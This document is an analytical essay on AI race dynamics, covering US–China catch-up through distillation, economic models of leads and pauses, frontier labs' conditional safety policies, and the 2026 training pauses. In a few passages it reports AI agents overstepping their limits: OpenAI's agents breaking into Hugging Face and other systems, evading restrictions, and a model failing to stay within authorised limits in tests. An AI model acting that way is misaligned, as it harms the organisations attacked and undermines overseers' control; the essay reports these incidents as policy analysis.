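In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking. Epoch's measure differs from AISI's, so this doesn't prove the gap had widened again. But it is evidence against one technology executive's prediction, made to NDTV that July, that the gap would soon disappear.

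### The dispute over distillation

The American and Chinese governments disagree about how much of this catching up is improper copying. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. It accuses six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, of taking billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models in breach of their terms of use, often through intermediaries that hid who was making the requests. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and believe the Chinese government probably knows about it. They say distillation makes development much faster and cheaper, and that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of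 the data.

China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusation was baseless. According to a translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. It accused Washington of double standards and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

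The agencies' account contains at least one mistake about dates. They say that DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models by distilling American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among those models, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek updated V3 later that year, so the agencies may have given the wrong period. The ministry mostly defends distillation as normal practice and doesn't say that Chinese companies avoid it. Some distillation almost certainly happened, but how much it contributed is unclear. Large models train on trillions of tokens, so a few billion distilled tokens would be a small share of the data, though possibly the most useful share.

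A follower that copies the leader's models but also does its own research could overtake a leader that slowed down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's conclusion that Chinese companies "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models, reported in AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), would be right only if those companies did nothing but imitate. After years of controlling chips, Washington may also have to treat a model's outputs as technology transfer, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Outputs are much harder to control than chips because AI companies earn money by selling them.

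### Gan's law of catching up

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, combines copying and the follower's own research in one equation. If the leader stops, the gap *G* closes at a speed of

*a* + *δG*

where *a* is the follower's own research and *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. Own research closes a fixed amount each month. Diffusion closes a fixed share, so it slows down as the follower runs out of things to copy. The catch-up time is

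ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*, where *u* = *δG*/*a*

and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops.

In Gan's main example, a follower with a calendar lag of six months needs twelve months to catch up after the leader stops. If the gap is 100 points and the follower has been keeping pace, both sides have been gaining 16.7 points a month. At that speed, the follower would catch up in six months. For catching up to take twelve months, most of the follower's progress must at first come from a source that fades as the gap closes. The values that fit are 3.4 points a month from its own research and 13.3% of the remaining gap each month from diffusion, which initially provides 80% of its progress.

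| Months since the leader stopped | Gap left (points) | Speed from own research (points a month) | Speed from diffusion (points a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

The follower covers more than two-thirds of the distance in the first half of the year and the rest in the second half. A leader with a calendar lead of only six months would therefore still be ahead after pausing for six months.

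The 80% follows from the lag and the catch-up time, which Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody has measured it. The twelve-month catch-up time is a judgement, because no leader has ever stopped. The result is also sensitive to the lag. With the same catch-up time, a lag of four months implies that diffusion provides 94% of the follower's progress, and a lag of eight months implies 58%. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and that lag would imply about 70%.

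The equation also treats diffusion as steady, but a follower that stole the weights of the leader's best model would close the gap at once. If both sides then carried on as before, the gap would be 55 points six months later, according to the equation. Parity would therefore be brief unless the follower could repeat the theft or use the stolen model to speed up its own research.

### What copying does to a lead

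A leader can try to escape a follower by going faster. If the leader moves at a constant speed, the gap settles at the size where the follower's own research and diffusion together match that speed. In the example above, Gan's formulas give these results once the gap has settled.

| Leader's speed | Gap (points) | Calendar lag (months) | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as fast | 37 | 4.5 | 7 |
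| Unchanged | 100 | 6 | 12 |
| Twice as fast | 225 | 6.8 | 17 |

When the leader doubles its speed, the follower eventually doubles its own without doing any more research, so the leader's spending partly pays for its rival's progress. The leader gains less than a month of calendar lag, and on these numbers it could not get more than 7.5 months ahead at any speed. But it gains five months of catch-up time, because a follower facing a wider gap has more to do by itself after the leader stops. Speed therefore has some value to a leader that intends to pause later.

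In this example, speed alone could not produce the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. Halving diffusion would eventually double the lag to 12 months, but the near-term benefit is smaller. In Gan's fuller model, which allows for growing compute, halving diffusion lengthens today's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Small cuts of the same percentage in either add about the same time, roughly 0.6 months for a 10% cut. A government that relies on export controls to slow the follower's research therefore has as much reason to stop its own companies' secrets from leaking.

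A lead also shrinks if the leader slows down. A leader that halves its speed stays ahead, but the catch-up time falls from twelve months to about seven. If it slows to less than about a fifth of its original speed, the follower's own research is faster and the follower eventually overtakes it.

Copying can also make a rival look more aggressive than it is. In Richardson's arms race, a country pays for every weapon it adds to match its rival. With diffusion, a follower can keep pace while doing only a fifth of the work. A leader that mistakes this for a crash programme may speed up. The follower then speeds up too, because it is copying the leader, and the leader may take this as proof that it was right. The same mechanism supports ChinaTalk's argument that Chinese developers would slow down if American ones did, though the leader would have to accept a smaller margin.

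### Parity for groups that nobody can deter

A follower that releases open weights brings everyone else closer to the frontier too. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in July 2026, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of AI systems, were all Chinese and open. Open models have also become more useful. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that earned Anthropic its revenue.

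The equipment needed to run a capable model has also become cheaper. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. If that continues, people can run models at home that are as capable as those only a few companies had the year before.

Deterrence works between states because each has cities, armed forces and data centres to lose. A criminal gang that has downloaded a model has no large data centre to sabotage, and its victims may not know who it is. A treaty between the US and China wouldn't bind it. AISI points out that once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can remove the safeguards. In AISI's tests, the safeguards on recent open models barely hindered the testers.

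Such a group would match last year's frontier only in the quality of its model. It would have far fewer chips than a state, so it couldn't run thousands of copies or train a successor. But some attacks need only one capable system. A policy that keeps two governments at parity can therefore reduce the risk of war between them without reducing this danger.

Both governments have reason to worry about it. The Korea Times reported that in September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that hostile groups could use models such as Claude and GPT to find and exploit software flaws. His warning was about American closed models, but Chinese open models carry the same risk and are easier to obtain.

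### Using the delay to build defences

Even if dangerous capabilities will spread, defenders can use the months before that happens to find and repair software flaws, as the makers of Firefox did with Claude Mythos Preview. AISI calls these months preparation time. They give a lead a purpose that doesn't depend on winning a race.

How much time defenders gain depends on who gets the model first. Suppose followers publish an equivalent six months after a closed model goes on general sale. If the developer gives the model only to defenders for four months before general sale, they have ten months to prepare instead of six. Restricting access adds the most time when followers depend on distillation, since they can't collect outputs from a model they can't use. It adds less when followers can rely on their own research. The developer also gives up four months of ordinary sales, which it may be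 unwilling to do if a rival is about to release something similar.

Finding a software flaw doesn't protect users until someone writes a fix and they install it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that an open model could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. Software makers therefore need to deliver fixes faster, because a fix may otherwise help attackers before it protects anyone.

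Open models can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used the open model GLM-5.2 to defend itself. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this overstates the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both points have some force, but Hugging Face is a technology company with expert staff, so its success is weak evidence that hospitals or small towns could do the same. They will probably need the most time to prepare. The White House's voluntary system for checking certain closed models for hacking risks reportedly doesn't cover open models, so officials may get less warning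 of open releases, which can't be recalled.

### Publishing everything at once

Developers could also deliberately speed up copying by publishing every finding as soon as they make it. Gan (2026) finds in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that this could slow a race down, even though it sounds like a way to accelerate AI.

In this model, three companies advance from AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each divides its compute among serving customers, safety research and capability research. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all three. If they avoid catastrophe, one company wins a commercial prize, and a company that finishes earlier is more likely to win. A one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.

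A company's willingness to slow down depends on how much it would lose by waiting. If all three companies delay for a month, their only loss is a month's wait for their profits, which reduces their value by 0.25%. A common rule would therefore impose the delay if it raised the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at least 0.25%. A company that delays alone loses another 2.5% because it becomes less likely to win the prize, for a total of 2.75%. Its delay also removes only a third of the danger that a delay by all three would remove. It will therefore wait only if a month's delay by all three would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 8.3% or more, which is three times 2.75%.

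| | Compute used for capability research | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three companies racing** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **No advantage in finishing early** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule for all three** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Publishing all findings immediately gives the same result as the common rule. No company can get ahead, so speed no longer helps a company win the prize. Extra research by one company also moves all three forward together, so it improves that company's own finishing date only a third as much as before. This matches the company's one-third share of the extra danger, so each company weighs risk against reward as the three would jointly. This parity differs greatly from parity between secretive rivals, who each hope to open a small lead.

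The inputs are illustrative. Gan took the race's length of 18 months and its 75% chance of catastrophe from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their compute on research. The 18 months is therefore an assumption rather than a prediction. The model's results are the effects of changing the rules, and these depend on the assumed danger. If a race carried a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, Gan's formula would give about 48 months under the common rule. If the chance were below about 12%, no contest for a prize could explain why companies race as hard as the model assumes.

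The 69-month figure also depends on compute doubling every six months throughout, an increase of almost 3,000-fold. Companies that spend 0.06% of their compute on capability research can finish only because of this growth. They might not keep buying chips at that rate if their models were improving so slowly.

Gan writes that real releases fall short of the ideal because they come late, developers keep some research private, and published findings also reach foreign rivals. Even a six-month delay would leave much of the contest in place, since a head start of that length multiplies a company's odds against each rival by about 1.6 under Gan's formula. Developers who publish weights don't necessarily publish the methods behind them. In 2026, most of the best open models came from followers, while the leaders kept their main discoveries private.

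The model also leaves out misuse, because the catastrophe in it is a loss of control over AI. Full publication would give criminals the same findings as the three companies, so it could reduce the risk of losing control while increasing the risk of misuse. Companies could limit misuse by sharing findings only among themselves, but they would then have to prevent leaks and stop everyone else from distilling their models.

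Partial copying might even make the race faster. In Gan's model, companies spend 11% of their compute on capability research when two are racing, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the most the model allows, when there are four. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then 81%. Copying that is good enough to bring a fourth company into the race, but too slow to remove the advantage of being first, would therefore add to the pressure to race. Copying in 2026 looks more like this than like Gan's ideal, since open models trail by several months and more companies are close to the frontier.

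## How the logic changes when the racers are companies

Gan's model is about companies, but most theories of arms races are about states. A company has different aims from a state, usually loses less by coming second, and has to obey a government. Some of these differences make a race between companies easier to slow than a race between states, and others make it harder.

### What companies have at stake

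Richardson and Jervis mostly treat a state as a single decision-maker that wants to survive and controls its own weapons. Real states don't fully fit this description. During the missile gap, for example, the American armed services and Congress pressed for more missiles than the defence secretary wanted. Companies differ from this description in other ways.

A defeated state may lose its independence, but a company that falls behind mainly loses revenue, and if it fails, its staff can take their knowledge elsewhere. So enmity, Armstrong and colleagues' measure of how bad losing is compared with a disaster, should be lower between companies. In their model, a company that is two months ahead at an enmity of 0.25 can take eight months of precautions, as much as a country that is eight months ahead at an enmity of 1.

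Enmity between companies can still be high if one thinks the other is reckless. According to Lawfare, Dario Amodei left OpenAI because he feared it didn't take the dangers of AI seriously enough, and he then founded Anthropic. Someone with that fear might consider a rival's victory almost as bad as a disaster. In the model, this puts more pressure on a developer to cut its own precautions, so the people most worried about AI could find it hardest to slow down.

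Companies also sell the capability they are racing to build. A government can keep a missile in its silo for decades, but an AI company earns little from a model that nobody can use. Sales pay for the next model, and any delay costs money even if no rival is close. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic warned investors in the IPO prospectus it filed in October 2026 that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue.

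Unlike hostile states, rival companies may share owners. Google develops its own frontier models and has invested in Anthropic, while Microsoft has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. An investor with shares in several developers gains less when one takes customers from another, and loses on all of them if one causes a catastrophe. In theory, such investors should prefer a slower race. But they don't necessarily control decisions about training, and founders and employees with most of their wealth in one company have more to gain from beating the others.

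Finally, companies answer to courts and regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit the requirements of a Californian law on frontier AI and the European Union's code for general-purpose models. The law can also make a company's claims easier to believe than a government's, since no court can punish Washington or Beijing for lying to the other about its AI programme. Tech Trenches is scornful of Anthropic's announcements but, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, accepts that the company probably did delay a training run.

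### A race that continues whatever China does

Amodei says in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. Suppose the leading American company is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and eight months ahead of the best Chinese company. If export controls widened the gap with China to 24 months, the company would still be only two months ahead of its nearest American rival. If China caught up completely, the company would have two close rivals instead of one. No company can therefore use the national lead to proceed more cautiously without risking its place among the others.

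Competition between American companies can also worsen the race with China. A Chinese official who sees faster American models and larger data centres can't easily tell whether the companies are trying to beat China or each other. If Beijing assumes they are trying to beat China and speeds up, American officials will have better evidence of a race with China than before.

The US government could slow all its AI companies at once, and a rule that delayed each equally would leave their order unchanged. The rule's main competitive disadvantage would be a smaller US lead over other countries. That is why the race with other countries is such a popular argument against domestic rules. The AI Action Plan makes this argument, as does the American Enterprise Institute in its warning about a unilateral moratorium.

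Some rules would shrink the American lead more than others. In late November 2026 Amodei proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports. At worst, each wait would delay American progress by two or three months. If companies built two such models a year, they would lose four to six months annually, which would use up a lead of six to 12 months in one to three years. The loss would probably be smaller, because companies could keep improving models by other means and, if ChinaTalk is right, Chinese developers would slow down too. The foreign race is therefore a good reason to limit the length of a pause, but not to reject rules altogether.

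The US government has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, according to the Associated Press. The Accord doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Auditors might catch a company that neglects its own safety rules, but a company that wants to slow down still has to worry that the other five will get ahead.

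### The argument for staying at the frontier

Anthropic warns about the dangers of advanced AI while building it. The company calls this "a calculated bet" in an explanation that Lawfare quotes. It reasons that if others will build powerful AI anyway, careful developers should be among the leaders instead of leaving that position to less careful ones. In the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei adds that a company that refuses to build AI deprives people of the technology's benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers.

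A company at the frontier can study the most capable models and show that customers will buy from a careful developer. It can also influence its rivals through hiring. Amodei says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top".

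Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example may push other companies to race towards better safety practices, but its models also push them to race towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's own standards are far too low. He adds that a company can set an example from second place or a tie for first, and says Amodei admits this.

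If that is right, the argument supports parity more than a lead. A careful company would have to be close enough to the frontier for its research to be relevant and for the best researchers to want to join it, but it would not have to release the most capable model first. In practice, though, the companies are only months apart, so one that aims to stay just behind the leader still has to go almost as fast.

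The premise that powerful AI is coming regardless is also weaker when many companies rely on it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes the claim that "if we don't build it, then they will". Each company that makes this claim becomes another competitor that the others can cite. The premise is strong for a small developer, whose withdrawal would hardly change anything, but weaker for one of the three or four leading companies, because rivals copy a leader's methods and speed up when the leader does.

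Anthropic shows some sign of having the influence it hopes for. Amodei's September essay, which called on developers to slow the pace of capability improvements, won support from OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, according to Asianet Newsable. However, Altman had his own reasons to agree, because OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face that July. All three also gave up much less by endorsing an essay than they would by delaying a model.

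### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for when their models become dangerous, and some of each company's rules depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's original policy implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

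Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its recommendations for the industry are stricter, and it says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

An appendix sets out when the company will delay. It applies to "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 means roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

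| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
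| A close competitor is careless, or the evidence is unclear | No commitment to delay |

The first promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic has written the safety-margin argument into its own rules. It will use a lead to be cautious if it has one, but near parity it promises to wait only if its rivals are careful too. The company has promised least in the situation in the last row of the table, which is the most dangerous one in the formal models.

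Uncertainty also weakens the promises. Anthropic admits that it will often not know which situation it is in. A company can't easily get "clear evidence" about its rivals' unreleased models when public tests cover only released ones.

There are good arguments for the change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that under the old policy, concluding that a model had crossed a danger threshold could force the company to take costly measures or pause, which gave it an incentive not to reach that conclusion. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the new version, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar promises. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast". A commenter on the post, on the forum LessWrong, replies that the old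 text gave clear conditions for a pause and calls the move to a conditional policy "massive".

The commenter is right about how much changed. A rival or regulator could once have held Anthropic to a threshold, but now they would first have to show that Anthropic was ahead. Later versions soften this slightly. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, says the appendix does not rule out other pauses and that the company "would strongly consider" them. This allows Anthropic to pause in other cases but does not require it to.

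OpenAI's clause, by contrast, lets the company relax its own requirements for a dangerous capability if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* announced the change in April 2025, and the full text is in its *Preparedness Framework*.

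The last condition limits how far standards can fall. Suppose safeguards were scored from 0 to 100, OpenAI scored 90, and a careless rival released a model that scored 60. OpenAI could drop to 61 but no lower. If every company followed the clause, none would undercut another, but one company that ignored it could lower the minimum for the rest.

The condition about overall risk is looser than it sounds. In deciding whether safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* explains that such comparisons are appealing because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to measure their absolute probability well, while it may be possible to say which of two models is riskier. But small additions accumulate. If ten companies each raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe by half a percentage point, each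 can call its own share minor, although together they have raised it by about five points.

Coggins and colleagues (2025) make a broader criticism, summed up in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the clause may change.

### More companies with the same resources

These promises suggest that each company would prefer a slower race but doesn't want to slow down alone. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this problem. In the model, companies divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that their AGI causes a catastrophe.

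The model predicts that if more companies share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed. Progress becomes faster, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives. As a simplified example, suppose a company's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. A sole developer gains nothing by going 10% faster, since it was already certain to win. One of two equal companies would improve its chance from 50% to 52.4%, a relative increase of about 5%. One of ten would go from 10% to 10.9%, a relative increase of about 9%. A company with more rivals therefore gains more, relative to its chance of winning, by moving resources from safety to speed.

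When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though AGI has become a bad bet for whoever builds it. In UChicago Harris (2026), an interview article from the school where two of the three authors work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had taken part, so the company "may as well participate" and hope to win.

This is easier to understand with invented numbers. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the company that builds it and nothing to the others, while every company loses 200 in a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 40%, the winner can expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20, so every company would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if three companies are going to build it anyway, a fourth that stays out can expect −0.4 × 200, or −80. If it joins with a one-in-four chance of winning and the risk stays at 40%,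 it can expect 0.25 × 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −65. It therefore joins unless its entry would raise the chance of catastrophe above about 47%.

The argument for staying at the frontier rests on the same calculation, except that here the benefit is profit instead of influence. The calculation also explains how an executive can sincerely ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. In the example, a rule that stopped all four companies would leave each at zero, which is better than anything it could achieve alone. As Bueno de Mesquita says in the article, companies may support common rules because the rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

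Critics offer a less flattering explanation, that leading companies want rules newcomers can't afford to follow. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who says Amodei's proposals would let incumbents write the rules and shut others out. Both explanations can be true. In the model, having fewer companies would make the race safer, so shutting out newcomers would have a benefit. It would also leave more power with the remaining companies, and OpenAI defends competition partly as a way to prevent that concentration.

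The number of companies also determines whether more computing power lowers the risk. Extra resources for each company always bring AGI sooner. Below the critical number, they can also lower the risk, according to UChicago Harris, because companies can do more safety work alongside their research. Above it, the effect reverses. A limit on compute could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded race but increase it when only two or three companies are competing. Nobody knows which side of the critical number the industry was on in 2026, so governments can't yet use the model to decide whether to restrict chips.

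A government that seeks parity with its rival by subsidising several new companies adds racers as well as capability, and may make both countries less safe. A publicly funded project that put safety first could have the opposite effect, since the model predicts that private companies would respond by being more careful.

The same mechanism makes unconditional promises valuable. If one company convincingly commits to going more slowly, its rivals feel less pressure and slow down too. Anthropic argued in February that a company that paused alone would let careless rivals take the lead. These predictions conflict, and the companies' conduct later in the year gives some evidence of which is right.

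### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI was the first of the two to suspend its most advanced training. The company began to spend more on supervision in August, after the attack on Hugging Face and as its new model, Astra, neared a critical level of hacking ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring added about 20% to the compute OpenAI needed. If that applied to all of OpenAI's work, the company could do about a sixth less with the same chips.

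In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI has since acknowledged that the pause hurt it competitively. In November OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters had reported in September that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

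Anthropic may have made its largest sacrifice earlier. In a post quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei says that the company held its Mythos model back from February to June, and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. On 30 November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had moved the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company had also begun waiting 14 days before using any new frontier model in research to make later ones more capable.

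If Anthropic's nearest rival was three months behind, a six-week delay would use up almost half of its lead. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei said would make up for some of the delay. Customers noticed little difference because two new models had come out on 9 November.

The delay also has to be weighed against Anthropic's speed. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated in November that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would advance as far in the remaining 46 weeks of a year as it would have in 92 weeks at the old speed. Its progress over the whole year would still be about 77% faster than the year before.

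Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can learn much from such a pause. Only Anthropic knew the original date and will decide when the work is good enough to resume. The prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors before Amodei presented it to the public as an example of safety. These are fair objections to treating the delay as a binding commitment. But the delay may still have cost Anthropic money, since it had told investors in a legal document that such measures could.

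Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, which shows that a listed company can announce a slowdown without its share price collapsing. The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because an index provider was adding the company to its indexes at the close of trading, which forced some funds to buy.

### How rivals responded

OpenAI answered Amodei within hours. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities, and said developers should have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each limit. They want competition in which many companies can succeed instead of a race with one winner. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. It also reports OpenAI's complaint that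 it had to decide on its own pause without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

That complaint points to a weakness in the hope that one company's restraint will spread. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result holds only if rivals believe that the company has really slowed down. If nobody can verify the pause, rivals have little reason to relax, even if the company is sincere.

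Google apparently didn't slow down while OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back. According to Freedom Bunker, it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Freedom Bunker mostly reposts other sites' material, so the count needs better confirmation. Companies also plan releases long in advance, so Google may have trained these models before either rival stopped. Still, there is no public sign that Google delayed a training run in response.

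### Whether the pauses count against a spiral

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused while their competitors were only months away, so a close rival does not make restraint impossible. Anthropic went further than its own policy required. By Tech Trenches' account, its first pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same, but its November delay had no such condition. These pauses are evidence against the idea that companies at parity must match each other's every move. Richardson said his equations described people who did not stop to think, which does not seem to fit these two companies.

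There is little evidence against a weaker version of the spiral, in which the race accelerates over several years even though companies sometimes pause. METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic was moving much faster at the end of 2026 than at the start. No company is known to have lost its place among the leaders by pausing. The pauses show what companies will do when caution delays them by weeks or a few months. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model predicts that close rivals can accept delays that short if being first by a small margin isn't decisive.

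OpenAI's pause also followed incidents in which its agents had broken into other organisations' systems or evaded restrictions. After such an incident, a company faces lawsuits, investigations and worried customers, so it has a selfish reason to fix the problem whatever its rivals do. It has less reason to guard against a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people and that a competitor might cause anyway. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint for its own sake, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. However, the company had disclosed break-ins by its models that summer.

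Amodei does not think voluntary pauses by companies such as Anthropic are enough to slow the race, so he wants Congress to impose the waiting period and the safety tests on every American developer. He still calls a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

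## Whether near equals can agree to slow down

Congress could slow every American developer, as Amodei wants, but no legislature can bind both the United States and China. An agreement between them would last only while each side preferred keeping it to breaking it, and the same is true of voluntary promises of restraint between companies. Two papers from autumn 2026 analyze when rivals would keep such a promise, and in both the answer depends largely on how soon one side can see what the other is doing.

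### Two companies and a moving safety line

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two companies that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed between 0 and 1, and it sets the level of capability that people know how to handle. There is no danger while the more capable company stays at or below that level. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk may grow as the company moves further past the level. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

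Until then, each company earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows. Its own progress affects its earnings more than its rival's progress does, so both earn more if they advance together. Neither ever wins outright, so this is closer to the endless competition that Arbel and Tokson expect than to a race for superintelligence.

Suppose the companies are level with each other and with safety research. They can both race at full speed, or both pace, which means advancing only as fast as safety does. Pacing brings slower growth and no danger. Both companies earn more by pacing together than by racing together when

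effective hazard ≥ (1 − safety speed) × (own-gain rate − rival-loss rate)

The effective hazard is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth as much as it is under the actual, changing risk. The own-gain rate is how fast a company's profit grows from its own full-speed progress, and the rival-loss rate is how fast that profit shrinks from its rival's full-speed progress.

In an invented example, safety research advances at 0.5 of full speed, a company's own progress adds to its profit at a rate of 0.3 a year, and its rival's progress takes away 0.2. The difference between the two rates is 0.1, so the threshold is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or roughly a 5% chance of disaster a year. If the companies also discount future profits at 20% a year, pacing is worth 1/(0.20 − 0.05), or about 6.7 times this year's profit. Racing makes profits grow twice as fast but exposes them to disaster,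 so it is worth the same as pacing at a hazard of 0.05 but only 5.0 times this year's profit at a hazard of 0.10.

### Why both could keep racing when both would rather not

That calculation compares two outcomes but doesn't show which one the companies will reach, because each controls only its own speed. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions, shown here with the same invented numbers.

| Effective hazard (a year) | Which pattern is stable |
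|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Only racing |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Racing and pacing |
| Above 0.15 | Only pacing |

Below 0.05, a company is guaranteed at least the value of a joint race if it goes at full speed, whatever its rival does, so it would not keep a promise to pace. From 0.05 upwards, pacing can last. An agreement therefore becomes possible at the same threshold at which it becomes worth having.

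Racing stops being stable only at a higher hazard, equal to (1 − safety speed) × own-gain rate, or 0.15. The hazard has to be higher because a company that slows down alone recovers none of the growth it loses, whereas it would recover part of it if its rival slowed down too. At a hazard of 0.10, two companies could go on racing indefinitely for a value of 5.0 each, when pacing would give each of them 6.7, because each expects the other to race. Katzke and Futerman describe the same trust dilemma between states.

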